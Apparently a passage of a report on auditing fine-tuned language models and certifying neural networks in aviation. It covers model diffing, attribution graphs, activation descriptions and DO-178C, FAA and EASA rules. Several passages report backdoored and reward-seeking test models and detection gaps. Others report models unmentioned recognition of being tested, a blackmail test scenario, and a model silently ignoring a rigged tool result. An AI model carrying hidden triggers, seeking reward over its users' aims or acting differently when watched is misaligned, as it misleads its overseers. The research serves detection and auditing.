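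Diff Mining needs scores for the whole vocabulary from both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and the two models must divide text into the same tokens. The method of Brzozowski and colleagues doesn't work with a service that reveals only the few most probable tokens. A carmaker that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it has everything these comparisons need, but one that buys a finished assistant may have neither the base model nor the full scores.

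A publicly available model may partly substitute for a missing base model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training such a model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. This reduces the differences that come from ordinary training, but the harmless text doesn't include the situations that trigger a hidden behaviour. The method requires access to the suspect model's activations, so a customer who can only send messages can't use it.

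Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base doesn't reveal faults the base already had, because they cancel out in the subtraction. The carmaker is still responsible for those faults, as it is for the rest of the assistant. Comparison works best when someone has already examined the base model and the aim is to check whether the latest fine-tuning did anything unwanted.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) studied the case of a team that trusts its base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier, along with a few sentences describing what the update should change. In the main test, the update was supposed to improve the model's code for web requests. Some updates also contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. When the phrase appeared, the model wrote code that sent requests to an address ending in ".invalid"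 instead of ".test".

A script compared the two models without using the secret phrase, and a language model read the results alongside the brief, which described what the customer had asked for. In one version, the script used the weights to list the tokens most affected by the update. The language model flagged 40 of 47 updates with the backdoor and 7 of 320 harmless ones. When the brief allowed the new address, it flagged only 1 of the 47, because the same changed token now counted as requested work.

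In another version, both models received six example tasks with correct answers, and the script listed tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. With this list, the reader flagged 46 of the 47. Using outputs instead of weights helped most with adapters, where the reader flagged 41 of 48 backdoors from the models' outputs and none from the weights. Those adapters changed only some of the matrices, and one of the two tables in the weight analysis covered none of the changed matrices. Customers who receive adapters should therefore run the models as well as inspect the files.

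These figures come from a model with only 270 million weights and one kind of backdoor, which Bulut had in mind when designing the weight analysis. That analysis missed all 12 updates that changed a single character of the address, and found only 6 of 15 that added an extra request. The analysis exposed 15 of 16 backdoors when the bad examples made up 22% of the training data, but only 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method and tried to evade it.

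Of these methods, this one comes closest to traceability, because the brief is a simple form of requirement. An auditor can ask which requirement accounts for each unexpected token, much as an engineer tracing conventional code back to its requirements asks why line 42 switches on the hazard lights. If "toll" appears in the list for a voice assistant and nobody ordered advice about toll roads, someone has to explain why it is there.

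The check is incomplete because the list can omit changes that fine-tuning made to the model. Diff Mining's single pass left up to two-thirds of the 52 planted claims without a matching token. The method also counts only increases, so if fine-tuning made an assistant less likely to give a warning, the list might contain no obvious sign of it.

The forward check is weaker still. If the supplier trained the assistant to hand back control, "manual", "release" and "driver" should all appear in the list. Finding them there suggests that the training covered the right subject. It doesn't show that the assistant obeys 99,999 requests out of 100,000, or even one, since a model trained to refuse such requests might produce much the same words. It also doesn't connect the requirement to particular weights.

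## Attribution graphs and the tracing of one answer through a model

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can suggest what the training changed, but it doesn't explain how the model produced a particular answer, such as the insurance model's decision against a driver. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps from an input to an answer. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram that links the words of one prompt to one token of the answer.

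### Why a single neuron has no fixed meaning

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each combine many inputs into one activation. A typical neuron is active for several unrelated subjects, so an auditor usually can't find one neuron for "brake" and another for "toll". The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

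In this invented example, two neurons represent three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| toll | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| rain | −0.50 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 has an activation of −0.50, the text could be about tolls or rain, and both neurons' activations are needed to tell which. A concept's score is the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in that concept's row. When the text is about tolls, "toll" scores about 1 and the other two concepts each score −0.5. If all three concepts occur at once, the activations cancel to zero and none can be detected, so the scheme works only when few concepts are present at a time.

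A weight that feeds neuron 1 affects all three concepts, and a standard model uses nearly every weight to compute each token. An auditor therefore can't narrow the model down to the weights used for one answer.

### Building an attribution graph

The method replaces the shared neurons with features that are easier to interpret, much like those OpenAI used to find its toxic-persona feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

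1. Researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from a large set of features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model, the largest set had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record the active features. Wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original's output for that prompt.
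3. A program calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature s to feature t is aₛ × w, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
4. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the program removes the features and links that matter least to the answer. This usually leaves about a tenth of the features, at the cost of explaining 20% less of the behaviour.
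5. Researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They strengthen or weaken groups of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which could reach the same answer by a different route.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised the link between the two cities, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

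In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital. Both paths led to features that make "Austin" more likely. The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin.

In an example with invented numbers, the "Austin" features receive 2.0 from Texas, 1.5 from the features for naming a capital, 0.3 directly from Dallas and 0.2 from an error term. Texas supplies half of the total input of 4.0, and the 5% from the error term is unexplained.

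The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model:

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

The researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer.

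### Tracing a fine-tuned model

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the test model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to seek high scores from reward models. They found a feature for the invented claims about which responses those models rate highly. It was active for all 100 short messages that they formatted as a conversation with the assistant, but for only one without that formatting. Fine-tuning had apparently linked the claims to the assistant's role, whatever the messages were about.

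Suppressing this feature and related ones weakened the planted behaviours. After writing a poem, the model tended to add a rhyme about having written it, and suppression reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, 42% of 50 sampled continuations told the user to call 911 and 56% encouraged voting. With the features suppressed, 6% told the user to call 911 and none encouraged voting.

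The habit of recommending chocolate had more than one cause. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the reward-model features contributed only weakly to "chocolate". Most of the influence came through paths that linked recipes to chocolate directly. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed this answer to "vegetables", but engineers who blocked one path could easily leave enough of the other to produce the behaviour in other answers. The researchers also knew the model's hidden goal before they began, whereas someone investigating a car's voice assistant would have to work it out.

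### What the graphs leave out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of how the model responded to about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes and still cover only a small fraction of what the model computed.

Some of the gap comes from the replacement model's errors. The largest feature set for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the model's refusal of a request for malware with scrambled spelling, error terms accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words, so they couldn't find the source of the refusal.

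The graphs also don't explain attention. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph linked this answer to a feature marking B as the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model did this through its attention patterns, which the method copies without analysing.

By default, a graph includes only active features. If a voice assistant failed to hand back control because one feature had suppressed another, the suppressed feature would be missing from the graph. Researchers can look for it by comparing a request that works with one that fails, if they have a suitable pair.

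It is also uncertain how closely the replacement model follows the original's internal steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and found reasonably similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. The features can also combine several steps of a calculation. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version of the method with separate features for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, which the standard version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may not match what the model did.

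A trained person can often find the key steps in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the graph as a whole in one or two hours, but the checks take more time. Each graph covers one token of the answer to one prompt. Tracing a single token of each response to the car assistant's 500 test requests would take 500 to 1,000 hours before any checks. At the success rate Lindsey and colleagues report, about 125 of the graphs would be satisfying.

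They also considered using the method in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They concluded that failing to find a problem would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily have missed one.

Outsiders can try the method on small open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe free software that supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

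### Describing activations in ordinary language

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words, so nobody has to label features by hand. The activation oracles that the AuditBench agent used are one example. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's activations, then applied them without further training to fine-tuned versions of the same model.

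Some of the fine-tuned models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For instructions hidden in a prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. The oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

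The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly. An oracle is therefore useful mainly when direct questions don't reveal what a model has learned. The oracle also isn't trained to express uncertainty, and it often gives a wrong answer instead of no answer.

A question can also prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no question. One copy of the model turns an activation h into a text z, and another copy turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces the squared difference between the two activations:

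‖h − ĥ‖²

A description counts as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Anthropic used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This suggested that the model had learned in training to guess a user's native language from faint clues. As with the goblins, the researchers needed the training data to confirm the cause. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

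In another test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Attribution graphs are slower than descriptions, but they are well suited to testing an explanation that a description suggests.

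The researchers also gave the method to AI agents auditing the model that sought high reward scores. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agents found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without the method's descriptions, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools. The result depended on which layer the activations came from, and descriptions of a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models.

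The descriptions are also long, at about 500 tokens each, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text.

### Can the descriptions be trusted?

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, one included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text it described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but claims about the model's reasons can't be checked that way.

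In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training goal itself. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing a description of a model's activation changes the model's behaviour. They took a description of the activation midway through a rhyme about a rabbit, replaced the rabbit references with mouse ones, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the edited part of the description captured something the model used, but the test doesn't cover the rest of the description.

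Later work has improved the descriptions without solving this problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained the describing model to account for the range of activations that fit a text, which limited the growth of invented details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but applying the penalty throughout training made them vague.

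Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal what caused an error. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. A language model then tried to work out the cause from a description of the activation at the square. Their improvements raised most other scores but not this one, and training beyond the first 100 of 500 rounds didn't help either.

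Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. In a 2026 study, several activation-based methods predicted the effect of editing a prompt no better than a method that used only the transcript. An investigator who wants to know whether a driver's foreign name affected a verdict should therefore start by changing the name and rerunning the model several times, which requires only black-box access.

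### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a model why it gave an answer is much easier than tracing the answer, but the model's explanation may not match its calculation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Models learn to write explanations by imitating those in their training text, and they learn to do the calculation separately.

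A model can also work backwards from an answer it has been given. In another test, the user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and suggested that the result was 4. The graph indicated that the model had divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Its written working looked like a calculation that led to the user's answer.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning discloses what influenced the model, researchers add a hint to a question. When the model follows the hint, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found acknowledgement rates as low as 25% for some types of hint.

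*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates for several families of reasoning models, but the rates depended on the grader. A Claude Sonnet model graded 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of keyword matching and another language model graded 82.6% as faithful. For hints that invited sycophancy, the two results differed by 43 percentage points. A company that reports such a rate therefore needs to explain what it counted as an acknowledgement. The study also found that the reasoning often showed awareness of the hint when the final answer did not, which is a good reason for deployers to keep the reasoning in their logs.

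Unreliable reasoning can still be useful evidence. If the insurer's model writes that a driver's foreign name makes the account less credible, investigators have a specific suspicion to test, and reading the log takes almost no effort. But they can't conclude that the name had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Written reasoning can contain evidence that activation methods miss. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model's writing mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions of its activations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had described only 50 of the thousands of tokens in each response, but even descriptions of tokens close to the written remark didn't mention a test. The descriptions were more informative in a test of destructive actions during programming, where Anthropic found signs that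 the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, although its writing never mentioned this. An auditor has reason to use both sources, but can't conclude that an influence was absent just because one of them doesn't show it.

### What a successful trace would tell a certifier

A successful attribution graph partly shows what happened inside the model. It can identify steps that contributed to one token, and researchers can confirm that those steps mattered by changing them in the original model.

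A trace is more useful for showing that a model broke a requirement than for showing that it meets one. If features for a foreign name contributed to the insurance model's verdict, and suppressing them reversed it, the insurer would have good evidence that the model had broken its rule on liability decisions. If the graph instead led from "ran a red light" to the verdict, it would support the decision in that case. But the model might process another report differently, and the name might have had an influence that the graph did not show.

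For the car assistant, a trace might show how the phrase "let me drive" led to the command that hands back control. This resembles a record of which lines of a program ran during one test. The requirement also covers other phrases, and the trace would not show that they lead to the same command. It also would not support the backward check, because a graph of one request can't reveal every behaviour that nobody asked for.

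A certifier would also have to decide whether the explanation is reliable enough to use, because the European aviation regulator's definition of explainability requires information to be reliable as well as understandable. Engineers could attach a trace to a failed test to help find the fault. They would have to repeat the trace after retraining the model, because the new weights might produce the right command by a different path.

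## A small neural network under the rules for aircraft software

Most airborne software has to comply with DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee and accepted by both US and European regulators. The first version appeared in 1982 and the current one in 2011. Certifiers seldom need to explain a single output, because they can check which requirement each part of a program serves. That check is less effective for a neural network, even one that is tiny compared with a language model. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has nevertheless agreed on how one small network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, can comply with its rules.

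### Levels, links and coverage

Before anyone writes the software, safety engineers work out what could happen if it failed. The worst effect sets its design assurance level: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, Level B 69 and Level C 62, according to Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools. For 33 of the Level A objectives, someone other than the developer has to check the work, compared with 8 at Level C. Only nine of the standard's 43 verification objectives apply to Level D, according to the tables in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022).

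Regulators also set maximum failure rates for aircraft functions, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate the rate for a mechanical system from the known failure rates of its parts. Software fails because of design errors rather than wear. These errors are present in every copy, and there is no agreed way to calculate how often they will cause a failure, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains. Developers can't establish the rate by testing either, because by the 3/n rule they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. DO-178C therefore gives software a level instead of a failure rate, and developers have to show that they worked in a way that finds and removes errors.

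The standard doesn't explain why this process should produce safe software. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, NASA, 2018) reconstructed the implicit argument on the FAA's behalf and found many of its reasons hard to discern. It also found that the argument depends heavily on the separate safety assessment and on the system requirements. If both overlook a hazard, software can meet every objective and still be dangerous.

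At Level A, Zietsman explains, the links between requirements and code run through four layers. An altitude adviser might have these:

1. The system requirement is to recommend an efficient cruising altitude.
2. A high-level software requirement is that the recommendation never exceeds the aircraft's maximum altitude.
3. A low-level requirement is to replace any calculated altitude above the maximum with the maximum.
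4. The source code does this in two lines.

Tests check the requirements, and the links run in both directions. If a line of code has no requirement behind it, the developer has to remove the line or add a requirement that justifies it. Code for an option that an airline didn't buy can stay if the developer shows that it can't run by accident.

Structural coverage is a second way to find code that nobody asked for. Testers run the tests they wrote from the requirements and record which parts of the code ran. At Level C, every statement has to run. At Level B, every decision also has to go both ways. Level A adds a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, under which each condition in a decision has to change the outcome by itself. Take this line:

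```
if too_high or icing:
```

One test in which the aircraft is too high is enough to run the statements below the line. A second test, with neither condition true, makes the decision false. Level A requires a third test, with only icing true, to show that icing can change the decision on its own. If part of the code never runs during testing, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something that nobody intended.

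### What changes when weights replace the code

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes where these links break. Engineers can still write system requirements, and programmers can still show that their code computes the network correctly. But the network replaces the low-level requirements, and nobody can show that its thousands of weights follow from the higher-level requirements. The evidence on both sides of this gap can be complete. The car assistant's adapter leaves a similar gap between the requirement and the test.

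Structural coverage, by contrast, is too easy to achieve. A network's code repeats the same few operations for every neuron: multiply, add and apply a simple function. One test can run all the code, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. But nearly all the differences between a good network and a dangerous one are in the weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

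This invented formula, a sum of terms like those in a small network, recommends an altitude in hundreds of feet:

level = 410 − 0.6w − 40 × max(0, w − 98)

Here w is the aircraft's weight as a percentage of its maximum. At 50% the formula gives 380, or 38,000 feet. This single test runs every operation, including the last term, which contributes zero. At 100% the formula gives 27,000 feet, although the first two terms alone would give 35,000. If a programmer had written this sudden drop as a separate branch beginning "if w > 98", the test at 50% would not have run that branch, and the coverage record would have shown that it was untested.

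Developers can't avoid the problem by treating the weights as configuration data. DO-178C allows parameters in separate files, but the developer then has to verify all the behaviour they produce. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network that people can't interpret.

In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, the avionics company that developed the altitude adviser, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to machine learning. He argues that no layer, neuron or weight represents a design choice that an engineer could trace to a specific requirement. A document claiming such links would satisfy an auditor without making the aircraft safer.

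The objection is that traceability is meant to expose behaviour that nobody asked for, and a network can certainly have such behaviour. Cofer takes this seriously and asks how a developer can show that training introduced none. He describes how a program called Marabou mathematically checked the responses of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing across ranges of inputs. The network always turned away when another aircraft was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it didn't turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Neither a trace from requirements to weights nor full structural coverage would have revealed this fault.

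Cofer is right that links to individual weights would be of little use, but without them developers need another way to find unwanted behaviour. For small networks, a mathematical check such as Marabou's may work. In its review of neural-network certification, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts the practical limit of formal verification at a few thousand neurons, but a single layer of a language model can have more than that.

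For Level D software, Dmitriev and colleagues propose that developers train the network before the software process begins, then give it to programmers as the low-level requirements for the code. The standard's objectives for low-level requirements don't apply at Level D, and neither does structural coverage. The developer writes the high-level requirements in ordinary language and tests the finished software against them. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network that no longer learns in service can meet every Level D objective without new rules. The network is no easier to understand, but regulators can accept that because a failure would have only minor effects.

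### Collins's altitude adviser

Collins chose such a case for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function has design assurance level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations.

It gave pilots nothing new. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel in 2025 that the company aimed to test the certification path and had worked directly with the FAA for more than a year. Collins froze the network after training, so the same input always gives the same output and the FAA didn't have to assess a system that changed in service.

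Collins began by submitting a white paper with three kinds of evidence, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe:

- The design evidence covered the network's architecture, its intended use and its operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which it should work.
- The data evidence explained how Collins had collected and prepared the datasets and trained the network, including its tools and settings.
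- The performance evidence consisted of test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance and recorded the agreement in an Issue Paper, the document the FAA uses to settle new questions in a particular project. The Issue Paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment. The FAA didn't relax its demands on the network, even though the network was only one part of a larger software system.

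The agreement settles what Collins has to show but doesn't approve a product, and neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the FAA has approved one containing the network. Both accounts also rely on Collins staff, since Cofer is one of the paper's three authors. Neither gives the network's size or error rate, so outsiders can judge the kind of evidence but not its strength.

### Why bounded inputs help

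Cofer classes the choice of flight level as a problem with a simple operational domain. The best altitude depends on quantities such as weight, temperature and wind, which a developer can express as numbers between fixed limits. The software can reject inputs outside those limits, and the developer can test the network densely within them.

Tests at separate points can also support a conclusion about the inputs between them, if the developer knows how steeply the output can change. Suppose L is the greatest possible slope, t is a tested input and x is an untested one. The outputs f(x) and f(t) then differ by at most:

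|f(x) − f(t)| ≤ L × |x − t|

The steepest slope in the invented formula is 40.6, reached at weights above 98%. Testing at every tenth of a percent from 0 to 100 takes 1,001 tests and leaves no input more than 0.05 from a tested one. The output at any input can therefore differ from the output at the nearest tested input by at most 40.6 × 0.05, or about 2.03, which is roughly 200 feet. These tests would also expose the sudden drop.

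This works only with a few inputs. Five inputs with 50 values each have 312.5 million combinations, which a computer can run through a small network fairly quickly. With 1,001 values each, there are about 10¹⁵. Cofer suggests that networks with a few bounded numerical inputs might eventually qualify even for Level A, if developers combined dense testing or mathematical proof with careful control of the training data. He excludes networks that process images, and says complex networks can't yet meet these objectives.

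### The same evidence for a language model

Suppose an airline wanted a fine-tuned language model to answer a pilot's spoken questions about altitude. The pilot could ignore its advice, as with the Collins function, but the developer would find it much harder to supply the evidence.

| Property | Collins's altitude adviser | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A compact network | Often billions of weights, such as the 70 billion in AuditBench's test models |
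| Possible inputs | Numbers within stated limits | Any text, with about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens |
| Reference answer | The older algorithm can calculate one | A person or another model often has to judge the answer |
| Origin of training data | Collins could document its own datasets | The developer may have records only of the fine-tuning examples |

Having a reference answer may matter as much as the network's small size. Collins could run the older algorithm on any inputs and measure how far the network's recommendation was from the result, and could repeat this millions of times without asking anyone to judge an answer. For the language model, "Stay at 35,000 feet for now" and "I wouldn't climb yet" might both be correct, and a fluent answer might leave out a warning. Automated grading would help, but the developer would need evidence that the grader was reliable.

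Text also has no useful equivalent of a slope. A small change in an aircraft's weight should change the recommended altitude only slightly, but adding the word "not" to a request can reverse the correct answer. Testing a model on two similar sentences is therefore little evidence of how it will handle a third. Earlier experiments also suggest that complete records of the fine-tuning data wouldn't be enough to predict the model's behaviour.

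The developer could narrow the task by having the model choose one of ten fixed commands and asking the pilot to confirm it. That would make the outputs easy to check, though the pilot could still phrase the request in countless ways. If the worst outcome were minor, the traceability rules for Level D probably wouldn't rule the model out. Writing requirements for open-ended speech and testing the model adequately, including with abnormal inputs, would be harder. At Level C, the objectives for low-level requirements would apply, and the missing traceability links would again be a problem. An assistant that might fail to hand back control of an aircraft could hardly qualify for Level D.

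### From one case to general guidance

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its roadmap calls for starting with functions whose failure matters little, and for separating "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA planned position papers on particular uses for the first quarter of 2026, based on experience from several Issue Papers, but set no date for broader advisory circulars. It discusses language models mainly as tools that people on the ground might use to test software or review safety documents, and warns that the models can invent material.

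A single Level D agreement doesn't establish how much evidence a more critical function would need. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (2024), Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA listed suitable evidence for fixed networks but didn't say how much would be enough at each level.

By 2025 the FAA had told industry that it expected applicants to set requirements for certain properties of a trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. All six concern the model or its data, in line with the FAA's objection that the draft standard ED-324 concentrates too much on the development process. The FAA is asking for more direct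 measurement of a network than DO-178C requires for conventional code, where much of the argument relies on how the code was developed. Such measurements suit the altitude adviser well. For a language model, an applicant would first have to decide what counts as a small change to a sentence and what it would mean to cover all valid requests.

In 2025 the FAA also published *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, by Smith and colleagues, but it covers the agency's own systems for air traffic control and maintenance, not aircraft certification.

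In July 2026 the FAA published a study that it had sponsored at GE on a possible alternative to DO-178C for neural networks. The alternative rests on three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent** means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the system.
- **Correctness** means that the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
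- **Innocuity** means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity would replace the strict rule about extraneous code. A developer could keep an unrequested line, such as the one that switches on the hazard lights, by showing that its effects were acceptable. This suits neural networks better because the developer wouldn't have to assign a purpose to each weight, but would still have to show that the unrequested behaviour is harmless.

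*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince et al., 2026) applies the approach to a hypothetical Level A system that keeps an aircraft straight on the runway after touchdown. Three cameras feed three neural networks, each with only about 2,300 parameters. Each network receives an image reduced to 128 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The training data were 179,327 simulated images of a single runway. The network's squared error was four to six times as high on night images as in the other conditions.

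The researchers couldn't trace parts of the network to requirements, so they based their argument for innocuity on a list of failures. Developers have to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, then prevent or contain each one through requirements on the network or on the equipment that uses its output. The researchers placed one low-level requirement on the training data, which must include all known variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. They also required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

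That alarm would catch only some errors. If the three networks had learned from the same images, they might all make the same mistake at night, and the alarm wouldn't sound. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failures is complete for systems operating in the real world. They present the approach as promising but needing further work, and their report isn't FAA policy.

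This argument would be much harder to make for a language model. If the model's output were one of ten commands, other equipment could block some dangerous ones, such as a command to fly above the aircraft's altitude limit, but it couldn't easily recognise a permitted command that the pilot hadn't asked for. The developer would also need a convincing list of the model's possible failures, but the auditing agent in AuditBench often missed a planted behaviour even though every model had one.

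## The European proposals and the draft ED-324 standard for machine learning in aviation

European regulators started with general objectives that would apply to machine learning in every part of aviation, while the FAA is working from individual projects towards general guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance, called its Concept Paper, and a first proposal for formal rules. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is drafting a technical standard, ED-324, with the engineering society SAE International, which calls it ARP6983.

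All of these texts start from the fact that engineers can't trace a requirement to particular weights, so developers would trace the data, the training process and the tests instead. In a paper for a September meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that engineers may be unable to specify a learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, and that nobody can separate the behaviour from the data and training that produced it.

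### Where each text stands

None of the texts was binding on all applicants in early December 2026.

| Text | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them | Published in March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | First proposal for formal specifications on trustworthy AI | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed on 10 March 2026 |
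| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds more AI techniques, and systems that act with little or no human involvement | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| Second proposal | Would carry the general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation | Planned for 2026; no sign of publication by September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing machine learning | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

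Issue 02 can still affect a particular project. EASA says certifiers may cite Issue 02's guidance in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a special question about one product. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) also drew on EASA's earlier objectives in writing its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*.

The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, took longer than planned. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but EASA's list of consultations shows that it ran for four. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. It has a lot to cover, since EASA's terms of reference include the rules for aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic. The second proposal is probably running late, since it wasn't on the consultation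 list in late July and EASA's September paper mentions only the first.

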